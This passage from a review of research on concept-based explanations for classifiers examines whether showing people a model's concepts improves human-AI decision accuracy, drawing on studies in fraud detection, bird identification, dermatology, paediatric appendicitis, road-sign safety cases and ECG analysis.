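If the classifier is 80% accurate, someone who always follows it accepts all the good advice (r = 1) and rejects none of the bad (s = 0), so the team is also 80% accurate. If someone accepts 90% of the good advice and rejects 60% of the bad, the team's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, or 84%. An explanation that just makes people more sceptical raises s but lowers r. Good advice is four times as common as bad in this example, so s has to rise by four points to make up for each point lost in r.

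*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure reliance. The measures it lists include trust questionnaires and how often people's decisions agree with the AI. Neither is enough by itself, because people can trust a classifier more and agree with it more often without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people in two experiments. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and in the second, 342 judged which of two sparrow species was in a photograph. Each person classified ten items without being told whether their answers were right. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of them.

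The researchers expected people to find the emails familiar, but some of the model's concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", were open to interpretation. The sparrows were unfamiliar, but concepts such as "striped chest" were easy to see. Each model used only six concepts, far fewer than the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested.

There were four groups in each experiment. The table shows how often their answers were right.

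| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts did not significantly improve their overall accuracy over showing them the class alone in either experiment. With emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none. With birds, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without help. But their accuracies of 82% and 83% were not significantly different from the 79% of the group that saw the class alone, so this doesn't show that the concepts were responsible.

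The concepts did help people reject bad advice about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. But the model was wrong on only a fifth of the emails, so this 13-point gain adds less than three points to overall accuracy.

When the model classified a bird correctly, its help made people more accurate. People without help were right 74% of the time, compared with 85% for people who saw the model's predicted class, 90% for those who saw fixed concepts and 89% for those who could change the concepts. The overall figures imply that when the model was wrong, people without help were right about 70% of the time and those with fixed concepts about 50%. This difference was not statistically significant, but it raises the concern that concepts can make wrong predictions more convincing.

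### The people who used the controls

In the last group, people could click on a concept to switch it on or off and see whether the predicted class changed. They mostly used this as intended. With birds, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. But about a third of the group never changed a concept in either experiment.

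When Bogani and colleagues left out the 30 people who never used the controls in the bird experiment, the group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the class (p = 0.049). This comparison is biased in favour of the concepts. People who check concepts may be more careful in general, and the researchers could not remove the less careful people from the other group because it had no controls to ignore.

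Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection but think it is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because leaving out people who did not use the controls made no comparable difference with emails. However, the email results did shift in the same direction. Compared with people who had no help, the odds of a correct answer were 1.65 times as high for the whole group and 2.04 times as high for those who used the controls. Being careful may also matter more in an unfamiliar task. The safest comparison includes everyone in each group, and its difference between 83% and 79% was not significant.

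People also identified birds correctly more often when they had changed a concept (88%) than when they hadn't (79%). Changing the concept may have helped them, or they may have changed concepts mainly when they could see the bird's features clearly. A better test would require one group to check every concept and another to spend the same time looking at the bird.

Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 people who failed a check, 130 were in the group without help and nine were in the group that could change concepts. The people who remained in the group without help may therefore have been unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less useful than it was. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but an analysis of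 those 400 gave the same results.

### When concepts might help

Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, when the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and when people actively use the controls. These conditions are plausible, but the two tasks differed in several ways at once, so the experiments don't establish which differences mattered. The clearest benefit of showing concepts, rather than the class alone, came with emails the model got wrong, even though the task was familiar, the concepts were vague, and people could not change them.

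Some evidence suggests that vague concepts are a problem. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. The email model was also poor at detecting some of its concepts. It detected a request to open or use an attachment in only 7% of the test emails that contained one, although it classified 92.3% of all test emails correctly.

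A user who notices such mistakes may reject a correct prediction. In the bird experiment, among people who could not change the concepts, each wrong concept lowered the odds of accepting a correct prediction by about 28%. Wrong concepts made little difference among people who could change them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the 28% drop was not, so this is only weak evidence that letting people correct concepts protects their trust in correct predictions.

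The experiments may also exaggerate how much a model would help in practice. Bogani and colleagues removed senders' addresses from the emails so that participants could not rely on clues outside the model's concepts. In a real inbox, a suspicious address might expose a fraud without the model's help. For the bird task, they chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. This avoids a known problem with the collection but makes the task cleaner than most.

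### Blackjack and skin disease

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies of concept bottleneck models. In the first, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model suggesting moves. Its concepts described the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand. The researchers split the players into eight groups of 13, which differed in the model's accuracy (98.9% or 81.3%) and the kind of explanation. A move counted as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide.

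With the more accurate model, players who saw only the suggested move were right 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw fixed concepts. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the gain from concepts was statistically significant (p = 0.042).

The abstract, which is the same in the preprint and the published chapter, states that closer agreement with the model "did not translate to a significant increase in task accuracy". This is true of interventions, but accuracy was significantly higher when people saw fixed concepts. That result is weak because it comes from a one-tailed test, which tests for a difference only in the expected direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.084.

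Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so. When they did, they agreed with the model's original suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. With the accurate model, players who changed concepts were no more accurate than the others, which Furby and colleagues see as a sign of possible over-trust. But the players' bigger problem was under-reliance, since they agreed with the accurate model on only about 80% of moves, although it was right almost 99% of the time.

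The second study involved 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology. Each tried to distinguish melanoma from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, in ten images. The model was right on seven of them. Everyone could change the model's concepts, and half also saw heatmaps. Overall, participants were right 78.3% of the time, but nobody worked without the model or saw only its diagnosis, so the study can't show whether the model or its concepts helped.

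Doctors agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images where they changed no concepts, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they changed some. Furby and colleagues conclude that doctors over-trusted the model when they did not intervene, and that intervening brought their trust closer to its accuracy of 70%. A simpler explanation is that doctors changed concepts when they already disagreed with the diagnosis. Matching the rate of agreement to the model's accuracy is also the wrong goal. A doctor who accepted a random 70% of the model's diagnoses would match its accuracy perfectly but accept correct and incorrect diagnoses at the same rate.

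The study is still a useful check on Koh and colleagues' simulated interventions. The doctors' changes generally made the concept values more accurate but did not generally improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the predicted class. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weights concepts differently than people would. Some of the changes were probably experiments rather than corrections, since in nearly half of them the doctors tried intermediate values or adjusted the same concept repeatedly.

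The controls may have added to the confusion. Bogani and colleagues point out that the blackjack players had to set yes-or-no concepts with sliders, so it was unclear what a middle position meant. Furby and colleagues report better results for a document recommender, which became 20% to 47% more accurate when users edited its concepts.

### Dermatologists' accuracy, confidence and trust

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar model with 116 clinicians. The model looks for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of melanoma. The clinicians first worked without help, then saw the model's diagnosis, and finally saw the diagnosis with the detected features named and outlined on the image.

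The clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the model's diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The first increase was significant, but the second was not (p = 0.34). But the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by an average of 12% and their trust in the model's diagnoses by 18%.

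This extra trust does not seem to have been selective. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without the explanation and 67.9% of the time with the explanation. The increase was not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so a substantial increase in over-reliance remains possible. The explanation also showed the model's confidence, yet clinicians' average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was almost the same when the model was confident (6.95) as when it was uncertain (6.96).

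Chanda and colleagues expect greater trust to encourage doctors to adopt such systems. Wider adoption could improve diagnoses, since the clinicians in their study did better with the model's advice than without it. But the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped them recognise the model's mistakes.

A follow-up study did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, showed 16 images to each of 76 dermatologists while tracking their eye movements. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation as well (p = 0.013). With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well.

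The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain when the earlier one did not. The model was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and the dermatologists made their diagnoses without also having to rate their confidence and trust.

However, the dermatologists saw the same images twice, first without the explanations and then, at least two weeks later, with them. No group saw the diagnoses without explanations both times, so some of the 2.8-point gain may have come from practice. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled particular cases. But they could still have become better at the task or more familiar with the system.

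The explanations also seem to have taken some effort to use. When dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image without the explanation and 16.7 with it. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. Dermatologists therefore looked harder when they disagreed with the model, whether or not they saw an explanation.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

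Explanations might also help people learn when to rely on a classifier. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research in which teams performed better when people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. Researchers can test this understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's answers.

The results are mixed. CRAFT's concepts, for example, helped people predict the answers of one network but not of another. Reviews of the research also disagree. Bogani and colleagues say concept-based explanations help people predict a model's output, while Furby and colleagues write that they have underperformed at this. Both cite the same study by Dubey and colleagues in support.

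People can predict a classifier's answer without being able to tell whether it is wrong. Someone who learns that a network labels every dog on snow as a wolf can predict that it will call a husky on snow a wolf, but they have to recognise the husky to reject that answer. In practice, they can already see the answer and need to know whether it is right. People also may not act on what they learn about a network. In Adebayo and colleagues' study, people rejected the faulty classifier only if they had been warned about shortcuts and also saw TCAV scores.

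Concepts may also help by teaching people to do the task themselves. Bogani and colleagues describe an experiment by Das and colleagues in which people played two games alone, then with concept-based explanations, and then alone again. The explanations helped them improve between the first and last sessions. The evidence is limited because each group had only 15 people, but such a benefit could last when the AI is unavailable.

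### A better team or a better classifier?

Showing people the concepts may improve the decisions they make with the classifier, but it doesn't make the classifier itself more reliable. A hospital would lose any such gain if its doctors stopped checking the classifier's advice.

A team's accuracy also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Bogani and colleagues' email model was right on 92.3% of its test emails, but they chose a set for participants on which it was right only 80% of the time. People who saw fixed concepts were right on about 87% of the emails the model classified correctly and 68% of those it got wrong. If they did equally well on the full test set, the team's accuracy would be 0.923 × 0.87 + 0.077 × 0.68, or about 86%, which is lower than the model's accuracy alone. People would probably do better than this on ordinary emails, because the researchers chose many difficult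 ones for the experiment. Still, when a classifier is more accurate, people have more correct predictions to overrule by mistake.

The dermatologists also did worse than the models that advised them. In the 2024 study, the model's balanced accuracy on its own test images was 81%, compared with 73.2% for clinicians who saw its explanations. In Chanda and colleagues' follow-up, the figures were 86.5% and 82.7%. These results show that people can benefit from a classifier's advice and explanations but still reject too much good advice. They aren't enough reason for a hospital to leave diagnosis to the model, because the doctors had no access to patients' histories and a model may do much worse on images from another clinic.

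People can also use concepts to improve the classifier. Furby and colleagues describe experiments in which the data changed and participants then chose which concepts to delete from a model similar to a concept bottleneck model. Their choices improved the model more than random deletions did, and almost as much as further training. Deleting a concept affects every later prediction, so researchers can measure the gain on new data without anyone supervising the model.

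## What has been shown in hospitals, vehicles and other real settings?

Most experiments on concept-based explanations use research datasets, which can differ a lot from the cases a classifier handles in practice. Three kinds of test come progressively closer to real use. In a same-source test, researchers set aside part of their own data and test the classifier on it. In an outside test, the data come from somewhere else, such as another hospital. In a prospective test, researchers stop changing the classifier, then apply it to new cases as they arrive and count the errors.

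A network can do much worse in an outside test than in a same-source test, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did. In some studies, such as Chanda and colleagues' study of a model that infers melanoma from named features, doctors judge stored images. These studies measure real users' errors, but no patient's treatment depends on the answers.

### Appendicitis in children

Doctors often start with an ultrasound scan when they suspect appendicitis in a child, because it is cheap and involves no radiation. *Interpretable and intervenable ultrasonography-based machine learning models for pediatric appendicitis* (Marcinkevičs, Reis Wolfertstetter and colleagues, 2023) describes concept bottleneck models built to read these scans. The data came from 579 children admitted to one hospital in Regensburg, Germany, with 1 to 15 images per child. The nine concepts are findings that doctors look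 for, such as free fluid in the abdomen, inflamed tissue around the appendix, and whether the appendix is visible.

A single image rarely shows all nine findings, so the new models extract and combine features from every image before predicting the concepts. One version adds a channel of unlabelled features, since the nine findings may not be enough for a diagnosis. During training, a second network predicts the concepts from this channel, and the model is penalised when those predictions are accurate. This encourages the channel to hold only information that the concepts leave out.

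The researchers tested the models on a tenth of the children:

| Model | AUC for diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Standard network, one image | 0.70 |
| Concept bottleneck model, one image | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| Standard network, all images | 0.76 |
| Concept bottleneck model, all images | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Concept bottleneck model with extra channel, all images | 0.80 |

Relying on the concepts alone made the diagnosis less accurate, but adding the extra channel made it more accurate than the standard network's. However, the best model also had a second image encoder and learned from the concept labels, and the standard network had neither. The test set had only about 58 children, three quarters of whom had appendicitis. In a group like this, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.80 runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.92, so the best model's lead over the standard network's 0.76 could easily be due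 to chance.

A doctor who reads the nine concepts also sees only part of what the best model used. One version of that model predicted some of the concepts poorly. Its AUC was 0.85 for whether the appendix was visible but only 0.58 for free fluid, and it did no better than chance for a thickened bowel wall.

Replacing the predicted concepts with the recorded ones raised the AUC to about 0.85. Some of this gain may be circular, because the diagnosis label partly depends on the concept "visible appendix". Only 234 of the children had surgery, after which a laboratory could confirm the diagnosis. The others counted as having appendicitis if they had a high enough clinical score and an appendix at least 6 mm wide, which can be measured only if the appendix shows on the scan.

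The test data came from the same source as the training data, and Marcinkevičs and colleagues say the models need testing on data from other hospitals. The team has put one of the models online as a demonstration.

### The second hospital

In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, the group (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) later trained three different models, using standard methods, on data from 430 children from Regensburg and tested them on 301 from a hospital in Düsseldorf. The inputs were values that staff recorded, not images, and included symptoms, blood tests and all nine of the image model's concepts. The results therefore give a rough idea of how a concept bottleneck model might transfer if people supplied its concepts.

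The best model's AUC for diagnosis was 0.96 in Regensburg and 0.85 in Düsseldorf. For recognising complicated appendicitis, the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Adding data from 80% of the Düsseldorf children to the training set raised the AUC for diagnosis only to 0.87 and left the AUC for complicated appendicitis at 0.75, as measured on the remaining 60 or so children.

One likely reason is that the two hospitals recorded the same findings differently, so the same concept values didn't always mean the same thing. Among children with an entry for inflamed tissue around the appendix, the finding was positive for 71.7% in Regensburg and 16.4% in Düsseldorf. Regensburg had many more missing entries, perhaps because its staff often left the field blank when they saw nothing unusual.

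The researchers also tested how much the best model relied on each value by shuffling that value among the children and measuring how far the AUC fell. The width and visibility of the appendix and signs of peritonitis mattered most, much as they had in Regensburg, and the researchers saw no sign of a shortcut. An auditor who looked only at these importance scores would have had no warning that the model had become much less accurate.

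Outside researchers would need the Düsseldorf scans to test the image model. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), which reuses the released data, describes them as tables.

### Audits of medical classifiers

Audits can show which features a medical classifier relies on without leading to a correction. Kim and colleagues, for instance, had no way to make their network for diabetic eye disease give less weight to a misleading sign. In their audit of retinal photographs, Mollapour and colleagues tested systems that report concepts, so there was no diagnosis to correct.

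Newer tools generate altered images instead of concept scores. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes one that adds signs of disease to a picture of a healthy retina until a classifier's output changes. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* presents a similar tool for cancer tissue. A person can compare the original and altered images and name what changed. Both tools are designed to explain classifiers, so someone would still have to correct any faults the tools reveal.

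The best evidence that concept-based corrections help on medical images comes from laboratory experiments. Witte and colleagues deleted concepts linked to the scanning setup and got better predictions of cancer relapse on images from other setups. Delzer and Bender's concept-based repairs also reduced errors on images of ovarian follicles, but retraining the last layer without using concepts worked better. In both cases, the researchers knew about the problem before they started. No one appears to have used an audit to find an unsuspected fault, corrected the model, and then shown that it made fewer errors on new patients.

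### A safety case for recognising road signs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Standards for road vehicles require one, but it is hard to write for a neural network because nobody can fully specify what the network should respond to. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) used a concept bottleneck model to address part of this problem in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*. In their example, a car drives itself on a motorway and hands control to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign.

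The argument has the form of a tree. At the top is the claim that the system meets its safety requirements in a defined setting. Five claims support it, and the researchers use concepts for four of them:

- Specification: the developers have described the inputs well enough. Concepts define a roadwork sign as white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol.
- Design: the type of model suits the task. People can inspect the concept layer.
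- Performance: tests show that the model meets its requirements. Developers can set a target for each concept as well as for the class.
- Operation: the car detects faults while driving. Simple rules can reject impossible combinations of concepts.

The fifth claim is that the training and test data are sufficient.

The researchers first turn the written requirement "Roadwork signs shall be detected" into a target for recall, the share of roadwork signs that the model recognises. They then add a recall target for each of the four concepts. Even if the model meets each target, it may detect all four concepts together less often than it detects any one of them. If it detects each concept on 99% of roadwork signs and the misses fall on different images, it will miss at least one concept on 4% of the signs.

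The concept labels also add little independent evidence, because the researchers gave every sign in a class the same ones, as Koh and colleagues did with birds. A model could therefore predict "triangular" without using the sign's shape. The researchers acknowledge that correlated concepts make it hard to tell what the model has learned.

Researchers trained a concept model and a standard network 50 times each on a public collection of German traffic signs. Average accuracy was 97.34% for the concept model and 99.06% for the standard network, so the concept model made nearly three times as many errors. The share of roadwork signs it missed was also about two percentage points higher. The researchers blame this partly on rounding the concept values to 0 or 1, which they did to reduce leakage.

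The rules for use on the road might catch some of these errors. They require exactly one main colour and one shape, and allow at most one border colour, three numbers and three symbols. One priority sign broke two rules because the model had detected none of its concepts. But the only roadwork sign that the best concept model missed would have passed. The model detected everything except the construction symbol, and the remaining concepts, a white triangle with a red border, exactly describe a yield sign. The model got seven concepts wrong on a badly degraded image of an ice warning, but this image would also have passed because the detected concepts formed a valid description of a "keep right" sign. Costa de Araujo and colleagues don't report how many of the errors their rules would catch.

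The concepts made errors easier to diagnose because developers could see which concept had failed. The tests used stored images from the same source as the training images and did not involve a car. So far, the safety case shows how developers could organise an argument about safety, but its only measured effect on errors has been to increase them.

### Heartbeats and microbes

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, define concepts in the input instead of looking for them in a network's activations. They start with a dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and write each input x as

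x = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + d₀

where the amounts α are mostly zero and d₀ is whatever the patterns leave out. Because d₀ is included, the sum equals the original input and the network's answer stays the same. In the simplest version, the importance of a pattern is the change in the network's score when its part of the sum is removed. If the score is 4 and falls to 1 without a pattern, the pattern contributes 3.

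One study tested a concept-based explanation method on a network that classifies electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The network decides whether the main spike in each heartbeat, called the QRS complex, is narrow or prolonged. A prolonged spike can be a sign of heart disease. The study used 104,212 ten-second recordings, excluding borderline cases, and the network was 95% accurate on test recordings from the same source. The study's dictionary contained 300,000 waveforms of known width and position.

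The explanations suggested that the network classified a recording as "narrow" whenever it detected no wide spikes. If so, noise that hid the spikes should produce more "narrow" classifications. Schnake and colleagues added noise to the recordings and found that moderate amounts did this, although extreme amounts reversed the effect. A bias towards "narrow" would be dangerous in a wearable monitor, where movement often disturbs the signal, because a patient with a prolonged spike could appear healthy.

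This explanation predicted a failure before anyone had observed it, which is rare. But noise could push the answers in only two directions, so a guess would have been right half the time. An ordinary test with noisy recordings would also have exposed the problem. The researchers measured how much the network's scores shifted, not how many more errors it made, and did not report a corrected network.

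They did repair networks that recognise handwritten digits and had been trained with a watermark on every image of a 6. They removed the dictionary patterns that overlapped most with the watermark and retrained the networks. Accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of that of networks trained on clean images. However, they gave the procedure the watermark's exact location, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut wouldn't have.

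In the third experiment, Schnake and colleagues explained why two mixtures of microbes looked similar. Their dictionary consisted of mass spectra from 23 kinds of microbe grown separately. A mass spectrum records the molecules in a sample by mass. With the raw data, much of the similarity came from background signals that matched microbes absent from the mixtures. After filtering, it came almost entirely from species that both mixtures contained. Such explanations could help a laboratory choose how to prepare its data, but they didn't count classification errors in this experiment.

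### Missing trials

No published prospective trial appears to have counted errors with and without concept explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes six studies of concept-based explanations. In the largest, a prospective study, 46 participants at six hospitals judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, but people can find an explanation useful without making fewer mistakes. The review also describes a study in which seven radiologists assessed prostate scans more accurately with interactive concept explanations. In another study, heatmap explanations did not help ten radiologists detect lesions. These studies are too small and too different in design to establish that the type of explanation caused the difference in results.

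Explanations may add little to the benefit of the prediction itself. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. If that small improvement is real, a trial would need roughly 230 clinicians in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

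Rare errors require even larger trials. Suppose using concepts reduced a hospital's misdiagnoses from 5% of patients to 4%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 6,700 patients in each of two groups. Regensburg's appendicitis study gathered 579 children in six years, so at that rate one hospital would need about 140 years. Several hospitals could share the work, but their equipment and habits differ. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* notes that ultrasound images also vary with the person holding the probe, and that a heatmap that looks plausible on one frame may change on the next.

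Researchers also need a confirmed diagnosis for every patient, which is difficult when only those who have surgery get one. And the trial needs a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the concepts. In *Medical Professional Enhancement Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Fetal Cardiac Ultrasound Screening*, an explanatory chart raised trainee doctors' AUC from 0.616 to 0.748, but comparing their performance with and without the chart may not separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's help in general.

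Few research groups are ready to attempt such a trial. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included any explanations, and that concept-based ones remained largely unexplored. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology* reports that most published studies of explainable AI in fertility medicine use retrospective data from a single clinic.

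Incident records would be a poor substitute for trials. A report of a crash or missed diagnosis describes a failure somebody noticed, but usually not how many similar cases went well. Even a detailed report can't show whether the driver or doctor would have avoided the mistake if the system had displayed its concepts.
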